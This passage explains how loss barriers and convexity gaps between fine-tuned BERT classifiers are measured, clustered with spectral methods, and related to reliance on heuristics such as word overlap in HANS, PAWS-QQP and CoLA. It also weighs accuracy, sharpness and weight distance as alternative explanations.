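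Accuracy can also drop where there is no loss barrier. In another experiment by Hepburn and colleagues, two copies of a network trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10 had no barrier in the test loss, but the accuracy of their mixtures was about 16 points lower on average, so neither measure can replace the other. For the MNLI models, the two measures agreed on the barriers, where mixtures had higher loss and lower in-distribution accuracy. Away from the barriers, a lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy.

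### Sample size and the meaning of "near zero"

A sample of 512 examples is about 5% of MNLI's development set, so each measured loss contains some sampling error. Using the same sample for all 11 networks removes much of this error, because an unusually hard set of examples tends to raise all 11 losses together. The remaining error affects CG more than BH, because CG is the largest of 165 differences, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too high. Even if the true curve were flat, the measured CG would usually be slightly above zero.

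Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI measurements with 256 examples, half the original number. Both clusters kept the same models, but the finer ranking of models became less reliable, as the correlation between a model's position relative to the clusters and its HANS-LO accuracy weakened to −0.65.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made a similar check on small GPT-2 language models they had trained from scratch. Increasing the number of passages from 512 to 2,048 changed the barriers of eight model pairs by at most 1.31%. This result is less reassuring for BERT because each passage had 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 512 passages contained about half a million predictions, while a text classifier makes only 512 predictions on 512 examples.

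Sampling error also determines how small a barrier must be to count as zero. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the usual practice is to call two networks linearly connected if the barrier is smaller than the expected sampling error of the loss. Remeasuring a few pairs on fresh samples gives an estimate of that error. In the invented example, a CG of 0.08 would be solid evidence of a ridge if repeated measurements varied by 0.01, but no evidence if they varied by 0.10.

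A barrier can exceed the noise and still be small, so it helps to have a reference value. Speck and Shepard compared GPT-2 models that differed in a single row of one training batch. The average barrier between these models was 0.148, which is small compared with the average of 4.93 between models trained from different seeds. For a classifier with three labels, such as one trained on MNLI, a natural reference is the loss from giving each label a probability of one third, about 1.10. A mixture with a loss near that value does no better, by this measure, than a model that ignores the sentences.

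### The spacing of the grid

The true maximum may lie between two grid points, in which case the measured barrier is too low. How much this matters depends on the width of the hump. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derived an approximation for two networks that have each reached a minimum of the loss:

```
rise above the baseline at α  ≈  ½ · α(1 − α) · C
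```

C depends on the distance between the networks and on the curvature of the loss along the line near each one. If the curvature is similar at both ends, C is constant and the curve is a single arch with its peak at α = 0.5. The predictions were reasonably close to the actual barriers for image classifiers.

A coarse grid is adequate when the loss forms an arch that spans the whole line. If the peak fell halfway between two points of a grid with steps of 0.1, the measured height would be 1% too low. Entezari and colleagues could use the midpoint alone because, in their image classifiers, the barrier measured there differed from the maximum along the line by less than 0.0001.

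That shortcut would miss the ridge in the invented pair. The midpoint's loss of 0.46 is 0.04 below the baseline, so one would conclude that mixing helps. The approximation by Singh and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, since it predicts a curve that never drops below the baseline. Narrower humps are also easier to underestimate. For an arch that reaches only from α = 0.3 to α = 0.7, steps of 0.1 could understate the height by about 6%, and a hump less than 0.1 wide could fall between two grid points and be missed.

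Speck and Shepard list the possibility of missing a hump in the loss among their study's limitations, even though they used a grid of 21 points. They do not report a case where this happened.

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) interpolated between image classifiers after reordering their neurons to match, and found that test accuracy rose slightly near each endpoint before falling toward the middle. The average gain was 0.05 percentage points for networks of four times the normal width, 0.12 for eight times and 0.18 for sixteen times. The gain for eight times the normal width was measured at a proportion of 0.0075, which a grid with steps of 0.1 would skip. The curve has the same general shape as the invented example, with the best mixtures on either side of a worse middle. If the loss behaves similarly, a coarse grid would miss the bottoms of the dips and make CG slightly too low.

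Grids in published work vary widely:

| Study | Networks | Points on the line | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entezari and colleagues | image classifiers | midpoint only | training loss |
| Juneja and colleagues | BERT text classifiers | 11 | validation loss, training loss |
| Speck and Shepard | small GPT-2 models | 21 | held-out loss |
| Kiss and colleagues | image classifiers | 25 | accuracy |
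| Frankle and colleagues | image classifiers | 30 | error rate |

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares two methods for further training of large language models, uses an even coarser grid than Juneja and colleagues. It places the resulting models in one basin based on accuracy at five points, three of which are mixtures. This rules out a broad collapse in the middle, but not a narrow rise in loss or one that leaves the answers unchanged.

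None of these studies shows a barrier that a grid of 11 points would miss, so steps of 0.1 are a reasonable default. A simple safeguard is to measure a few pairs again with steps of 0.02, including some with a high CG and some with a CG near zero. If the finer curves are smooth and the values barely change, the coarse grid is good enough for the rest.

### Computing cost

One hundred models form 4,950 pairs. With nine new mixtures per pair, computing the full matrix of barriers means testing 44,550 networks on 512 examples each. Juneja and colleagues report that each matrix took 114 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), or about nine seconds per mixture if each pair ran once.

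The whole study took about 994 GPU-hours:

| Part of the study | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 100 QQP models | 500 |
| Fine-tuning 48 CoLA models | 10 |
| Four matrices of 100 models (one for MNLI, three for QQP at different stages of fine-tuning) | 456 |
| One matrix of 48 CoLA models | 28 |

Measuring barriers thus took almost half of the total. The reused MNLI models added nothing to the fine-tuning cost.

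The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so a matrix for 200 models would need about 460 GPU-hours. At the rates for QQP, the matrix would take more GPU time than the fine-tuning at around 435 models. Using only the midpoint would reduce the time for a 100-model matrix to about 13 GPU-hours, but it wouldn't give a useful CG, because the whole line would be the only segment with a measured point inside it. Checking one new model against ten existing ones requires only 90 mixtures, which would take about 14 minutes.

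## Grouping models by their barriers and comparing their behavior

One hundred models yield 4,950 convexity gaps, one for each pair. If the models occupy separate basins, the gaps should be small within each basin and large between basins, so a clustering algorithm should recover the basins from the gaps. If the resulting groups score differently on the diagnostic set, which the algorithm does not use, this is evidence that barriers and heuristics are connected.

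Juneja and colleagues used spectral clustering, which divides objects into groups using only the similarity between each pair. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains the method and its weaknesses.

### Turning gaps into similarities

Spectral clustering starts from similarities, which are high for objects that belong together. Convexity gaps are low for such objects, so each gap needs a conversion. A common choice is the Gaussian similarity function:

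```
s(A, B) = exp( −CG(A, B)² / (2σ²) )
```

The similarity between two models is 1 when there is no gap between them, 0.61 when the gap equals σ, and 0.01 when it equals 3σ, so σ determines which gaps count as large. Nearly every model looks isolated if σ is much smaller than the typical gap, and all the models look alike if it is much larger.

No firm theory exists for choosing σ. One rule of thumb sets it near the average distance from an object to its k-th nearest neighbor, with k around log n + 1 for n objects. For 100 models, that is the average gap to the fifth or sixth most similar model. Von Luxburg calls such rules ad hoc and warns that the clusters can be quite sensitive to the choice of σ. Juneja and colleagues do not state how they converted gaps into similarities, so repeating the analysis requires consulting their published code or trying several conversions.

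### From similarities to two groups

The following gaps between five models are invented. A and B are close, as are D and E. C lies between the two pairs, somewhat nearer to A and B.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | – | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | – | 0.02 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | – |

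With σ = 0.04, the gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 become similarities of 0.88, 0.46, 0.22 and 0.04. The algorithm then gives each model i a coordinate fᵢ, chosen so that similar models get similar coordinates. It does this by minimizing

```
sum over all pairs of models i and j of   s(i, j) · (fᵢ − fⱼ)²
```

Giving every model the same coordinate would make this sum zero but reveal nothing, so the coordinates must add up to 0 and their squares must add up to 1. Linear algebra provides the solution directly. One builds a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has each model's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative of each pairwise similarity everywhere else. The coordinates are the matrix's second eigenvector, counting from the smallest eigenvalue. (The first eigenvector is the useless solution in which all coordinates are equal.)

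The last step is k-means, an algorithm that looks for a given number of centers so that each point is close to one of them. With two centers, it puts A, B and C in one group, centered at 0.358, and D and E in the other, centered at −0.536.

| Model | Coordinate | Distance from center 1 | Distance from center 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.441 | 0.083 | 0.977 | −0.894 |
| C | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.728 | −0.562 |
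| D and E | −0.536 | 0.894 | 0.000 | 0.894 |

Juneja and colleagues compare the quantity in the last column with the models' behavior. It shows which group a model belongs to and how clearly it belongs there. C is in the same group as A and B but closer to the boundary, though how much closer depends on σ. With σ = 0.01, the two groups would have the same members, but C would have practically the same coordinate as A and B.

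A simpler method would choose the split that leaves the least total similarity between the two groups. Von Luxburg explains that this often separates a single object from all the rest. Splitting one model from 99 others cuts only 99 links, while splitting 12 from 88 cuts 1,056. Spectral clustering is based on a corrected measure, which divides the total similarity across the split by the size of each group and adds the two results. If all pairs had the same similarity s, this measure would equal 100 × s for both splits, so smaller groups would not be favored for their size alone. Spectral clustering only approximates the best split under this measure and is not guaranteed to come close.

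### The number of clusters

The analyst must choose how many groups the algorithm forms, and it will form that many whether or not the data contains them. Juneja and colleagues chose two. When they applied the same procedure to RoBERTa models, it also produced two groups, although the gaps showed no clear clusters.

The eigengap heuristic is one way to check the number of clusters. Small eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian indicate that the models can be separated by cutting only weak links, so a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest as many clusters as there are small eigenvalues. In the invented example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.45, 1.74, 2.07 and 2.31. The largest jump comes after the second, which suggests two clusters. Von Luxburg shows that the heuristic works well when the clusters are distinct but gives no clear answer when they overlap.

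Juneja and colleagues rely on pictures of the gap matrix instead. They sorted the models by HANS-LO accuracy and colored each cell by the size of the gap, so a group of connected models appears as a block. The blocks are visible for BERT on MNLI and QQP, which supports the choice of two clusters there. The pictures cannot rule out a third, smaller group or a division within the larger cluster. Computing the eigengap or repeating the clustering with three clusters would help check for these and take little extra work.

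### The two MNLI clusters

The out-of-distribution scores of the clusters on all three tasks were as follows:

| Task | Score | Larger cluster, mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | accuracy on HANS-LO | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP | F1 on PAWS-QQP | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA | Matthews correlation on out-of-domain sentences | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

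On MNLI, 12 of the 100 models fell into the smaller cluster. Their average accuracy on HANS-LO was about a third of the other cluster's, and the best of them scored about 16%. The clusters also differed slightly in ordinary MNLI accuracy.

Juneja and colleagues call models that do well on the diagnostic set "generalizing" and those that do poorly "heuristic". These labels are only relative, since even the typical "generalizing" model does well below chance on the HANS-LO pairs. It wrongly answers "entailment" on about 70% of them, compared with about 90% in the smaller, "heuristic" cluster. Both clusters therefore rely on word overlap, or on something that gives the same answers, but the "heuristic" cluster does so far more consistently.

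Every model in the smaller cluster has a low HANS-LO score, but a model with a low score may belong to the larger cluster. A score of 16% is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, so if that cluster's scores roughly follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 models also scored below 16%. Such models answer like those in the smaller cluster but have low barriers to the other models in the larger one.

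Based on the cluster sizes, means and standard deviations, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy. Most of the variation that McCoy and colleagues found is between models in the same cluster, mainly the larger one, where the standard deviation is 11 points. Sorting models into two basins explains part of the low tail, but not why one model in the larger cluster scores 20% and another 50%.

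### Why the larger cluster counts as syntax-aware

On the constituent examples in HANS, the order of the clusters is reversed. Models that do well on the non-entailed constituent pairs tend to belong to the smaller cluster, which does badly on HANS-LO.

The constituent rule gives wrong answers on these pairs, but a model can follow it only by recognizing grammatical units, such as "the actor slept" in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." Juneja and colleagues therefore call the larger cluster syntax-aware, meaning that its models tend to learn heuristics that depend on sentence structure. They call the smaller cluster syntax-unaware because its models' heuristics treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

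On this interpretation, the two clusters have learned different shortcuts, not correct inference, and the larger cluster's shortcut takes more knowledge of grammar. A model in the smaller cluster may avoid some constituent errors only because it never learned to identify constituents. In support of this, Juneja and colleagues found that models with high scores on these pairs tended to do worse on MNLI and on most of the other diagnostic examples. One would expect the opposite if they had learned how "if" changes the meaning of a sentence.

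They also considered whether the larger cluster might just be more sensitive to word order. The subsequence rule can test this because applying it requires attention to which words are next to each other but not to grammar. If word order were the main difference, cluster membership should predict how much a model relies on that rule. It predicted this poorly, and the clusters were less distinct on subsequence pairs than on the other two kinds. But all 100 models scored only between 1% and 14% on the subsequence pairs, which left little room for a difference to appear, so this is weak evidence against the word-order explanation.

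The syntactic interpretation has another difficulty. Because the HANS heuristics are nested, a model that strictly followed word overlap would also fail on all the constituent pairs. The smaller cluster's better scores on these pairs must come from something else, which the study does not identify. The scores are still low, at 24% or less.

### Interpolating between the best and worst models

In another experiment, Juneja and colleagues selected models by behavior instead of by barriers, taking the five with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the five with the lowest. They interpolated between pairs of these models and measured the loss of each interpolated model on both MNLI and HANS-LO.

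| Pair | MNLI loss along the line | HANS-LO loss along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-scoring models | clearly lower between the models | slightly lower |
| Two low-scoring models | no barrier, but less improvement | much lower |
| One of each | barrier | no matching barrier |

In the first column, models at either end of the ranking connect well to others at the same end and poorly to those at the opposite end, which is consistent with the clustering. The experiment used only these extremes, so the clustering of all 100 models is needed to determine whether the 90 in the middle also form groups.

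The fall in HANS-LO loss between two low-scoring models is more surprising. Both models rely heavily on word overlap, but mixtures of them have a much lower loss on examples where word overlap fails. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the low-scoring basin contains models that generalize better than the ones training produces there. If so, a model's basin does not fully determine its behavior.

Part of this improvement may be only a loss of confidence. With two labels, a mixture that raises the correct label's probability from 1% to 30% reduces the loss on that example from 4.6 to 1.2, but its answer is still wrong. In the experiment, lower loss did not consistently bring higher accuracy. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sign that mixtures in the two basins differ in calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. The HANS-LO result shows that the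 mixtures are less confident in their wrong answers, but it is weaker evidence that they have begun to use syntax.

On the straight line between a low-scoring model and a high-scoring one, the MNLI loss rises but the HANS-LO loss does not. Juneja and colleagues found the reverse on a curved path between such models, where the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant and the HANS-LO loss peaked partway. Models on such a path can therefore have a low MNLI loss and still do worse on HANS-LO than either endpoint. Because a barrier measured on MNLI does not directly show how the loss changes on the diagnostic set, one has to test the mixtures on both.

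### A possible reason why weight averaging helps text classifiers less

Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models can produce one model that is more accurate than any of them and no slower to run. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging was more effective for image classifiers than for text classifiers. They conjecture that the averages of text classifiers sometimes lie on a loss barrier because the models come from different basins.

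According to *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, averaging probably requires all the models to be linearly connected to each other on the task of interest, and the average has to be better than the originals, not just as good.

The cluster sizes on MNLI give an idea of how often models from different basins would meet. If one picks models at random from the 100, the chance of getting some from each cluster is:

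| Models averaged | Chance that they come from both clusters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 74% |

The damage would not grow at the same rate. If one of ten equally weighted models comes from the smaller cluster, it has a weight of only 0.1, so the average stays near the larger cluster and may miss the highest part of the barrier. Averaging one model from each cluster equally is riskier.

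The interpolation experiment fits the conjecture, since mixtures of similar models had a lower MNLI loss than mixtures of unlike models. Juneja and colleagues did not test whether barriers explain the earlier failures of averaging on text, but they suggest that distinguishing basins could improve averaging methods. A direct test would compare averages of models from one cluster with averages of equally accurate models from both clusters. Even if the conjecture is right, averaging within a cluster might preserve its heuristic. For example, averaging models that all rely on word overlap could produce a better MNLI classifier that still relies on it.

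### QQP, a clear split with a small difference

The QQP models also formed two clusters, with low gaps within each and high gaps between them. The clusters again differed in diagnostic score, but by much less than on MNLI. The F1 score on PAWS-QQP was 0.436 in the larger cluster and 0.424 in the smaller one. F1 is a kind of average of the share of pairs labeled paraphrases that really are paraphrases and the share of real paraphrases that the model finds, and a perfect model scores 1.

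The difference between the clusters is large relative to the spread within the larger one, at 2.4 standard deviations, because scores within each cluster vary so little. The clusters still overlap, since the best model in the smaller one scored about 0.433, only 0.6 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean.

The difference between the clusters looks less important when they are compared with a trivial model. If 31.3% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in PAWS-QQP overall, a model that called every pair a paraphrase would have an F1 of about 0.48. Even if the share were only 28%, its F1 would be 0.44, which is higher than either cluster's average. It would thus be misleading to say that one QQP cluster understands word order and the other does not. The gaps show a real division among the models, and the PAWS-QQP scores reflect it slightly, but what mainly separates the two clusters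 is still unknown.

The QQP results show why the size of a behavioral difference deserves as much attention as how sharply the models cluster. Juneja and colleagues report a correlation of magnitude 0.64 between a model's position relative to the two cluster centers and its PAWS-QQP score, close to the MNLI figure. A correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it can be equally high whether the models differ by 50 points or by one.

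### CoLA, a single model apart from the rest

Of the 48 CoLA models, 47 had no substantial barriers between them. All the large gaps involved the remaining model, which formed its own cluster. This outlier had the best out-of-domain score, a Matthews correlation of 0.576 compared with an average of 0.537 for the others. Its score on sentences from the same publications as the training data was about average.

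Juneja and colleagues regard this as another case in which disconnected models generalize differently. If disconnection were unrelated to the out-of-domain score, the outlier would have had a 1-in-48 chance of ranking first, or about 2%. Ranking last would also have counted as support, so the fairer figure is 2 in 48, or about 4%. This is suggestive, but it is one event, and they think chance probably determines whether such an outlier appears in a set of runs.

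The outlier's score is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of the rest. That alone is not decisive, because among 48 scores that follow a bell curve, at least one would be that high about a fifth of the time. The result is interesting only because the model with the highest score is also the one with the barriers.

One model is not enough to show that a second basin exists in the sense used for MNLI, which requires at least two models connected to each other but not to the rest. One model is also too few to estimate how much scores vary within such a basin. The different training program, with its larger barriers, further complicates the interpretation.

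On MNLI and QQP, the smaller cluster did worse on the diagnostic set, but on CoLA the lone model did better, so one cannot assume that the rare group has the bad heuristic. Discarding every model poorly connected to the majority would have removed the best CoLA model.

### Which barrier measure predicts behavior best

Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI clustering with other measures in place of CG. For each measure, they correlated the models' positions relative to the two cluster centers with their HANS-LO accuracy.

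| Measure | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| CG, training loss | 0.70 |
| CG, validation loss, 512 examples | 0.67 |
| CG, validation loss, 256 examples | 0.65 |
| Area under the loss curve | 0.67 |
| BH, validation loss | 0.49 |

(The paper gives the values for BH and for CG with 256 examples as −0.49 and −0.65. The minus sign arises because position is the distance from the larger cluster's center minus the distance from the smaller one's, so models nearer the larger cluster have lower values and higher accuracy. Swapping the centers would reverse the sign.)

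BH is the weakest predictor in the table, probably because it misses humps that stay below its baseline. The clusters were also less distinct with BH.

The area under the curve correlates with behavior as strongly as CG does, but its clusters were much blurrier in the matrix. Either measure would have worked here for ranking models by their probable reliance on word overlap. CG is better for deciding which models share a basin.

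The small differences among the top four rows are not meaningful, because with 100 models, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.77. Gaps in training loss predict HANS-LO accuracy no worse than gaps in held-out loss, so the prediction does not require held-out examples.

Membership is also a matter of degree. Juneja and colleagues observed that models in the larger cluster behave a little more like those in the smaller one when they are closer to the boundary. A model's cluster accounts for about 29% of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy, while its position accounts for about 45% (the square of 0.67). Reporting a new model's position is therefore better than reporting only its cluster, especially when the model is near the boundary, where a different conversion from gaps to similarities might put it on the other side.

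## Ruling out accuracy, sharpness and distance as the explanation

The clusters differ in how much they rely on word overlap, but a simpler property of the models could explain both the barriers and the diagnostic scores. The models in the smaller cluster might be slightly less accurate, sit in sharper minima, or be far from the other models. Accuracy and distance take much less computation to measure than a matrix of convexity gaps, so if either predicted the heuristic equally well, there would be little reason to measure barriers.

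### Accuracy

Models that do better in-distribution usually do better out-of-distribution. A cluster of somewhat worse models would therefore tend to score lower on HANS-LO even if it had no distinctive strategy. On MNLI, the larger cluster averages 84.4% and the smaller one 83.9%, a difference of about 49 out of 9,815 validation pairs.

Juneja and colleagues measure in two ways how well a score separates the clusters. In both, σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the larger cluster:

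```
mean difference  =  (mean of larger cluster − mean of smaller cluster) / σ
margin           =  (mean of larger cluster − best score in smaller cluster) / σ
```

For MNLI accuracy, the mean difference is (0.844 − 0.839) / 0.002 = 2.50. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 0.842, so the margin is (0.844 − 0.842) / 0.002 = 1.00. The results for all three tasks are:

| Score | Larger cluster, mean | Smaller cluster, mean | Mean difference | Margin |
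|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| HANS-LO accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| PAWS-QQP F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA, in-domain correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CoLA, out-of-domain correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.60 | −2.60 |

On MNLI, the two measures give opposite results. Juneja and colleagues rely on the margin, which is larger for HANS-LO, and conclude that cluster membership predicts out-of-distribution behavior better than it predicts ordinary accuracy. By the mean difference, ordinary accuracy separates the clusters better than HANS-LO does. The margin is also sensitive to a single model's score. If the best model in the smaller cluster had labeled ten more MNLI pairs correctly, the MNLI margin would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.5.

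Rounding makes the comparison even less certain. The ratios are calculated from figures rounded to three decimals, so a standard deviation given as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025. The mean difference for MNLI accuracy could therefore be between about 1.6 and 4.0, and the margin between about 0.4 and 2.0. Both ranges include the corresponding HANS-LO value. Membership accounts for about 29% of the variation in HANS-LO and about 40% in MNLI accuracy, but rounding alone allows anything from 21% to 63% for the latter, so this comparison is inconclusive too.

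Juneja and colleagues' results on the constituent pairs in HANS are a better reply, because the clusters' performance ranking is reversed there. If the larger cluster simply contained better models, it should do better on those pairs too.

The low gaps within the smaller cluster also suggest that accuracy is not the explanation. Earlier work on image classifiers found larger barriers between models with higher test error. If the 12 models in this cluster were merely worse than the others, we would expect barriers among them too, but they connect well to one another, which suggests that they are worse in the same way.

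The heuristic could also cause the lower accuracy, since a model that relies on word overlap should get some MNLI pairs wrong. But the strict version of the rule can't explain the whole difference of 49 validation pairs. Fewer than 0.1% of the training pairs contradict it, and the same share of the validation set would be fewer than ten pairs. The smaller cluster probably also does worse on other pairs, perhaps those where a false hypothesis reuses most of the premise's words but not all.

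On CoLA, accuracy clearly fails as an explanation, though only for a single model. The outlier's in-domain score is almost exactly average. (The paper's text puts the in-domain difference at 0.6 standard deviations and its table at 0.06. The means and standard deviation in the table give 0.06, so the text probably contains a typing error.)

On QQP, the in-distribution score separates the clusters better by both measures, and rounding can't reverse the order. Even the best model in the smaller cluster scores about five standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean. QQP also has no counterpart to the constituent pairs that could show a reversal. Juneja and colleagues accept that the relationship with ordinary performance is real. Until someone describes the two strategies better, it remains possible that the QQP clusters reflect little more than a difference in how well the models learned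 the task.

### Gaps and accuracy from the same examples

The table may exaggerate how well in-distribution scores separate the clusters. The labels of the official test sets are not public, so Juneja and colleagues used the validation set both to measure the gaps and to score the models. They measured each pair's gap on 512 validation examples and each model's accuracy on the full set.

The same chance variation can therefore affect both accuracy and the convexity gap. If a run happens to do badly on certain validation pairs, its accuracy falls, and the shape of its loss curves may change whenever those pairs are in the sample. The effect is indirect because the convexity gap is unaffected by a steady change in loss from one model to the other, so a model with a higher loss does not automatically get larger gaps. Still, Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap casts some doubt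 on the match between the clusters and in-distribution performance.

HANS-LO accuracy does not have this problem, because HANS has its own examples. Comparing the training-loss gaps with validation accuracy would have been a fair test of in-distribution scores too, but the paper compares the gaps only with HANS-LO accuracy.

The shared examples therefore give accuracy an advantage of unknown size in the table. Removing it could change the result on MNLI, where the comparison is close. On QQP, the advantage would have to be very large to change the result, since the mean difference is 7.00 for the ordinary score and 2.40 for PAWS-QQP.

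### Sharpness

Sharpness also does not easily explain the low gaps inside the smaller cluster. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when a model's weights are slightly disturbed, and many researchers have suggested that models at flat low points generalize better. It could cause barriers because the loss climbs quickly on the way from a sharp low point to another model. If the models that rely on word overlap were at sharper points, the barriers around them might have nothing to do with their heuristic. But two sharp low points should also have a barrier between them, unless they are very close together.

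Juneja and colleagues calculated sharpness as

```
100 × (highest loss nearby − loss of the model) / (1 + loss of the model)
```

"Nearby" means that each weight w can change by at most 0.00001 × (|w| + 1). If a model has a loss of 0.40 and the highest loss nearby is 0.54, its sharpness is 10. The search for the highest loss used 8,192 training steps that raised the loss instead of lowering it. The paper gives the sample size as 32,768 examples from MNLI's validation set, which has only 9,815, so anyone repeating the measurement should check the code. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted HANS-LO accuracy much better than its sharpness did.

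One null result of this kind is not conclusive, because sharpness depends on how one measures it. In the earlier toy network with the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², the weights 1 and 1 compute the same function as the weights 10 and 0.1, and both pairs have a loss of zero. Adding 0.01 to the second weight raises the loss to 0.0001 for the first pair and to 0.01 for the second, so the second pair looks a hundred times sharper. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Increasing the second weight by 1% raises the loss to 0.0001 for both pairs.

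Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured adaptive sharpness in 50 of the same 100 BERT models, chosen at random. Their worst-case version uses the disturbance that raises the loss most, and their average-case version uses the mean rise over 100 random disturbances. They computed both versions with three sizes of disturbance, with and without rescaling the models' outputs, which gave 12 variants. The rescaling was meant to keep a model from looking flatter merely because it was more confident.

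They compared sharpness with test error using Kendall's rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A positive value means that sharper models tend to do worse. The ranges over the six variants of each type were:

| Test examples | Worst-case sharpness | Average-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −0.11 to 0.05 | −0.37 to 0.04 |
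| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | −0.24 to −0.09 | −0.58 to −0.16 |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | −0.22 to −0.12 | −0.39 to −0.09 |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | −0.21 to −0.07 | 0.05 to 0.24 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of the variants predicts how well these models generalize. This is a fair reading of the worst-case results. For 50 models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between −0.19 and 0.19 about 95% of the time, and most of the worst-case values are in or near that range.

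The average-case results are harder to dismiss. A correlation of −0.58 means the sharper model made fewer errors on the lexical-overlap pairs in 79% of comparisons, far more than chance would produce even for the strongest of 12 variants. Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether flatter models generalize better, and a negative correlation is evidence that they don't. But a strong correlation in either direction matters for whether sharpness could explain the clusters.

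The signs of the correlations also fit the clusters. By the average-case measure, sharper models make fewer errors on lexical-overlap pairs and somewhat more on constituent pairs, as do the models in the larger, syntax-aware cluster. Average-case sharpness may therefore partly reflect cluster membership, with the syntax-aware models being sharper. The original suspicion was the opposite, that the models relying on word overlap were sharper. Neither study tested this directly, since Juneja and colleagues used only a worst-case measure and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not group the models by their barriers.

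A later paper, *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), argues that adaptive sharpness doesn't account for all the symmetries of transformers, the type of network to which BERT belongs. The part of a transformer that relates words to one another multiplies two weight matrices. Changes to one matrix can cancel out changes to the other, and these changes include more than simple rescaling. Da Silva and colleagues corrected for such symmetries and found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization in transformers on text and image classification. Applying their measure to the 100 BERT models would test sharpness as a rival explanation better than either earlier study did.

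### Distance between the weights

The Euclidean distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Computing it requires no examples and no new networks, unlike computing a barrier. All 4,950 distances between 100 BERT models take about half a trillion subtractions, which a graphics processor can do in minutes, whereas the matrix of convexity gaps took 114 GPU-hours.

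When Juneja and colleagues replaced the convexity gap with distance, they again found very strong clusters that predicted behavior on both MNLI and QQP. They consider it possible that barriers keep the groups apart during training but that the resulting distance matters most for a model's strategy.

They also describe an extreme case with no separate basins, in which the models sit around the foot of a round hill. A straight path between two neighbors would cross only the lower slope, while a path between opposite sides would go over the top. The convexity gap would then depend only on distance, and the two "basins" would be parts of one ring-shaped valley.

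To test this, Juneja and colleagues plotted distance against the convexity gap and fitted one straight line to pairs within a cluster and another to pairs from different clusters. If distance alone determined the gap, the two lines should match. Instead, distance increased more per unit of convexity gap within clusters than between them, although the plot showed no sharp division between the two kinds of pair.

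Different slopes within and between clusters are only weak evidence that distance doesn't explain the gaps, because a single curve can produce them. Suppose the gap always equals the square of the distance, so that distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to gaps of 1, 4, 9 and 16. Distance rises by a third of a unit per unit of gap between the first two points, but by only a seventh between the last two. Pairs within a cluster have smaller gaps, so a line fitted to them would be steeper even if every pair followed the same rule. Comparing pairs at the same distance would be more informative. If pairs from different clusters still had larger gaps, distance could not be the whole explanation.

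We also can't tell from the slopes whether distance or the convexity gap is more closely related to the heuristic. Clusters based on either measure predict HANS-LO accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show whether one measure adds information once the other is known. The two are not interchangeable in general, since Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barriers in fine-tuned language models.

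### Checks for a new study

A new study can hold accuracy fixed by adapting a method from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, on natural language inference, and repeatedly tested each model during training on seven out-of-distribution sets, including HANS and PAWS. For each set, they fitted a curve that predicted the out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score. They then correlated the residuals (actual score minus predicted score) between sets. The same two sets could correlate positively in one model and negatively in another, so a good result on HANS does not show that a model generalizes well elsewhere.

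For the clusters, one would fit a curve that predicts HANS-LO accuracy from MNLI accuracy across all runs, then compare the two clusters' residuals. If the curve predicts 20% on HANS-LO for a run with 83.9% on MNLI, and the run scores 10%, its residual is −10 points, which its MNLI accuracy does not explain. A consistent difference in residuals between the clusters would mean that they differ in more than measured MNLI accuracy.

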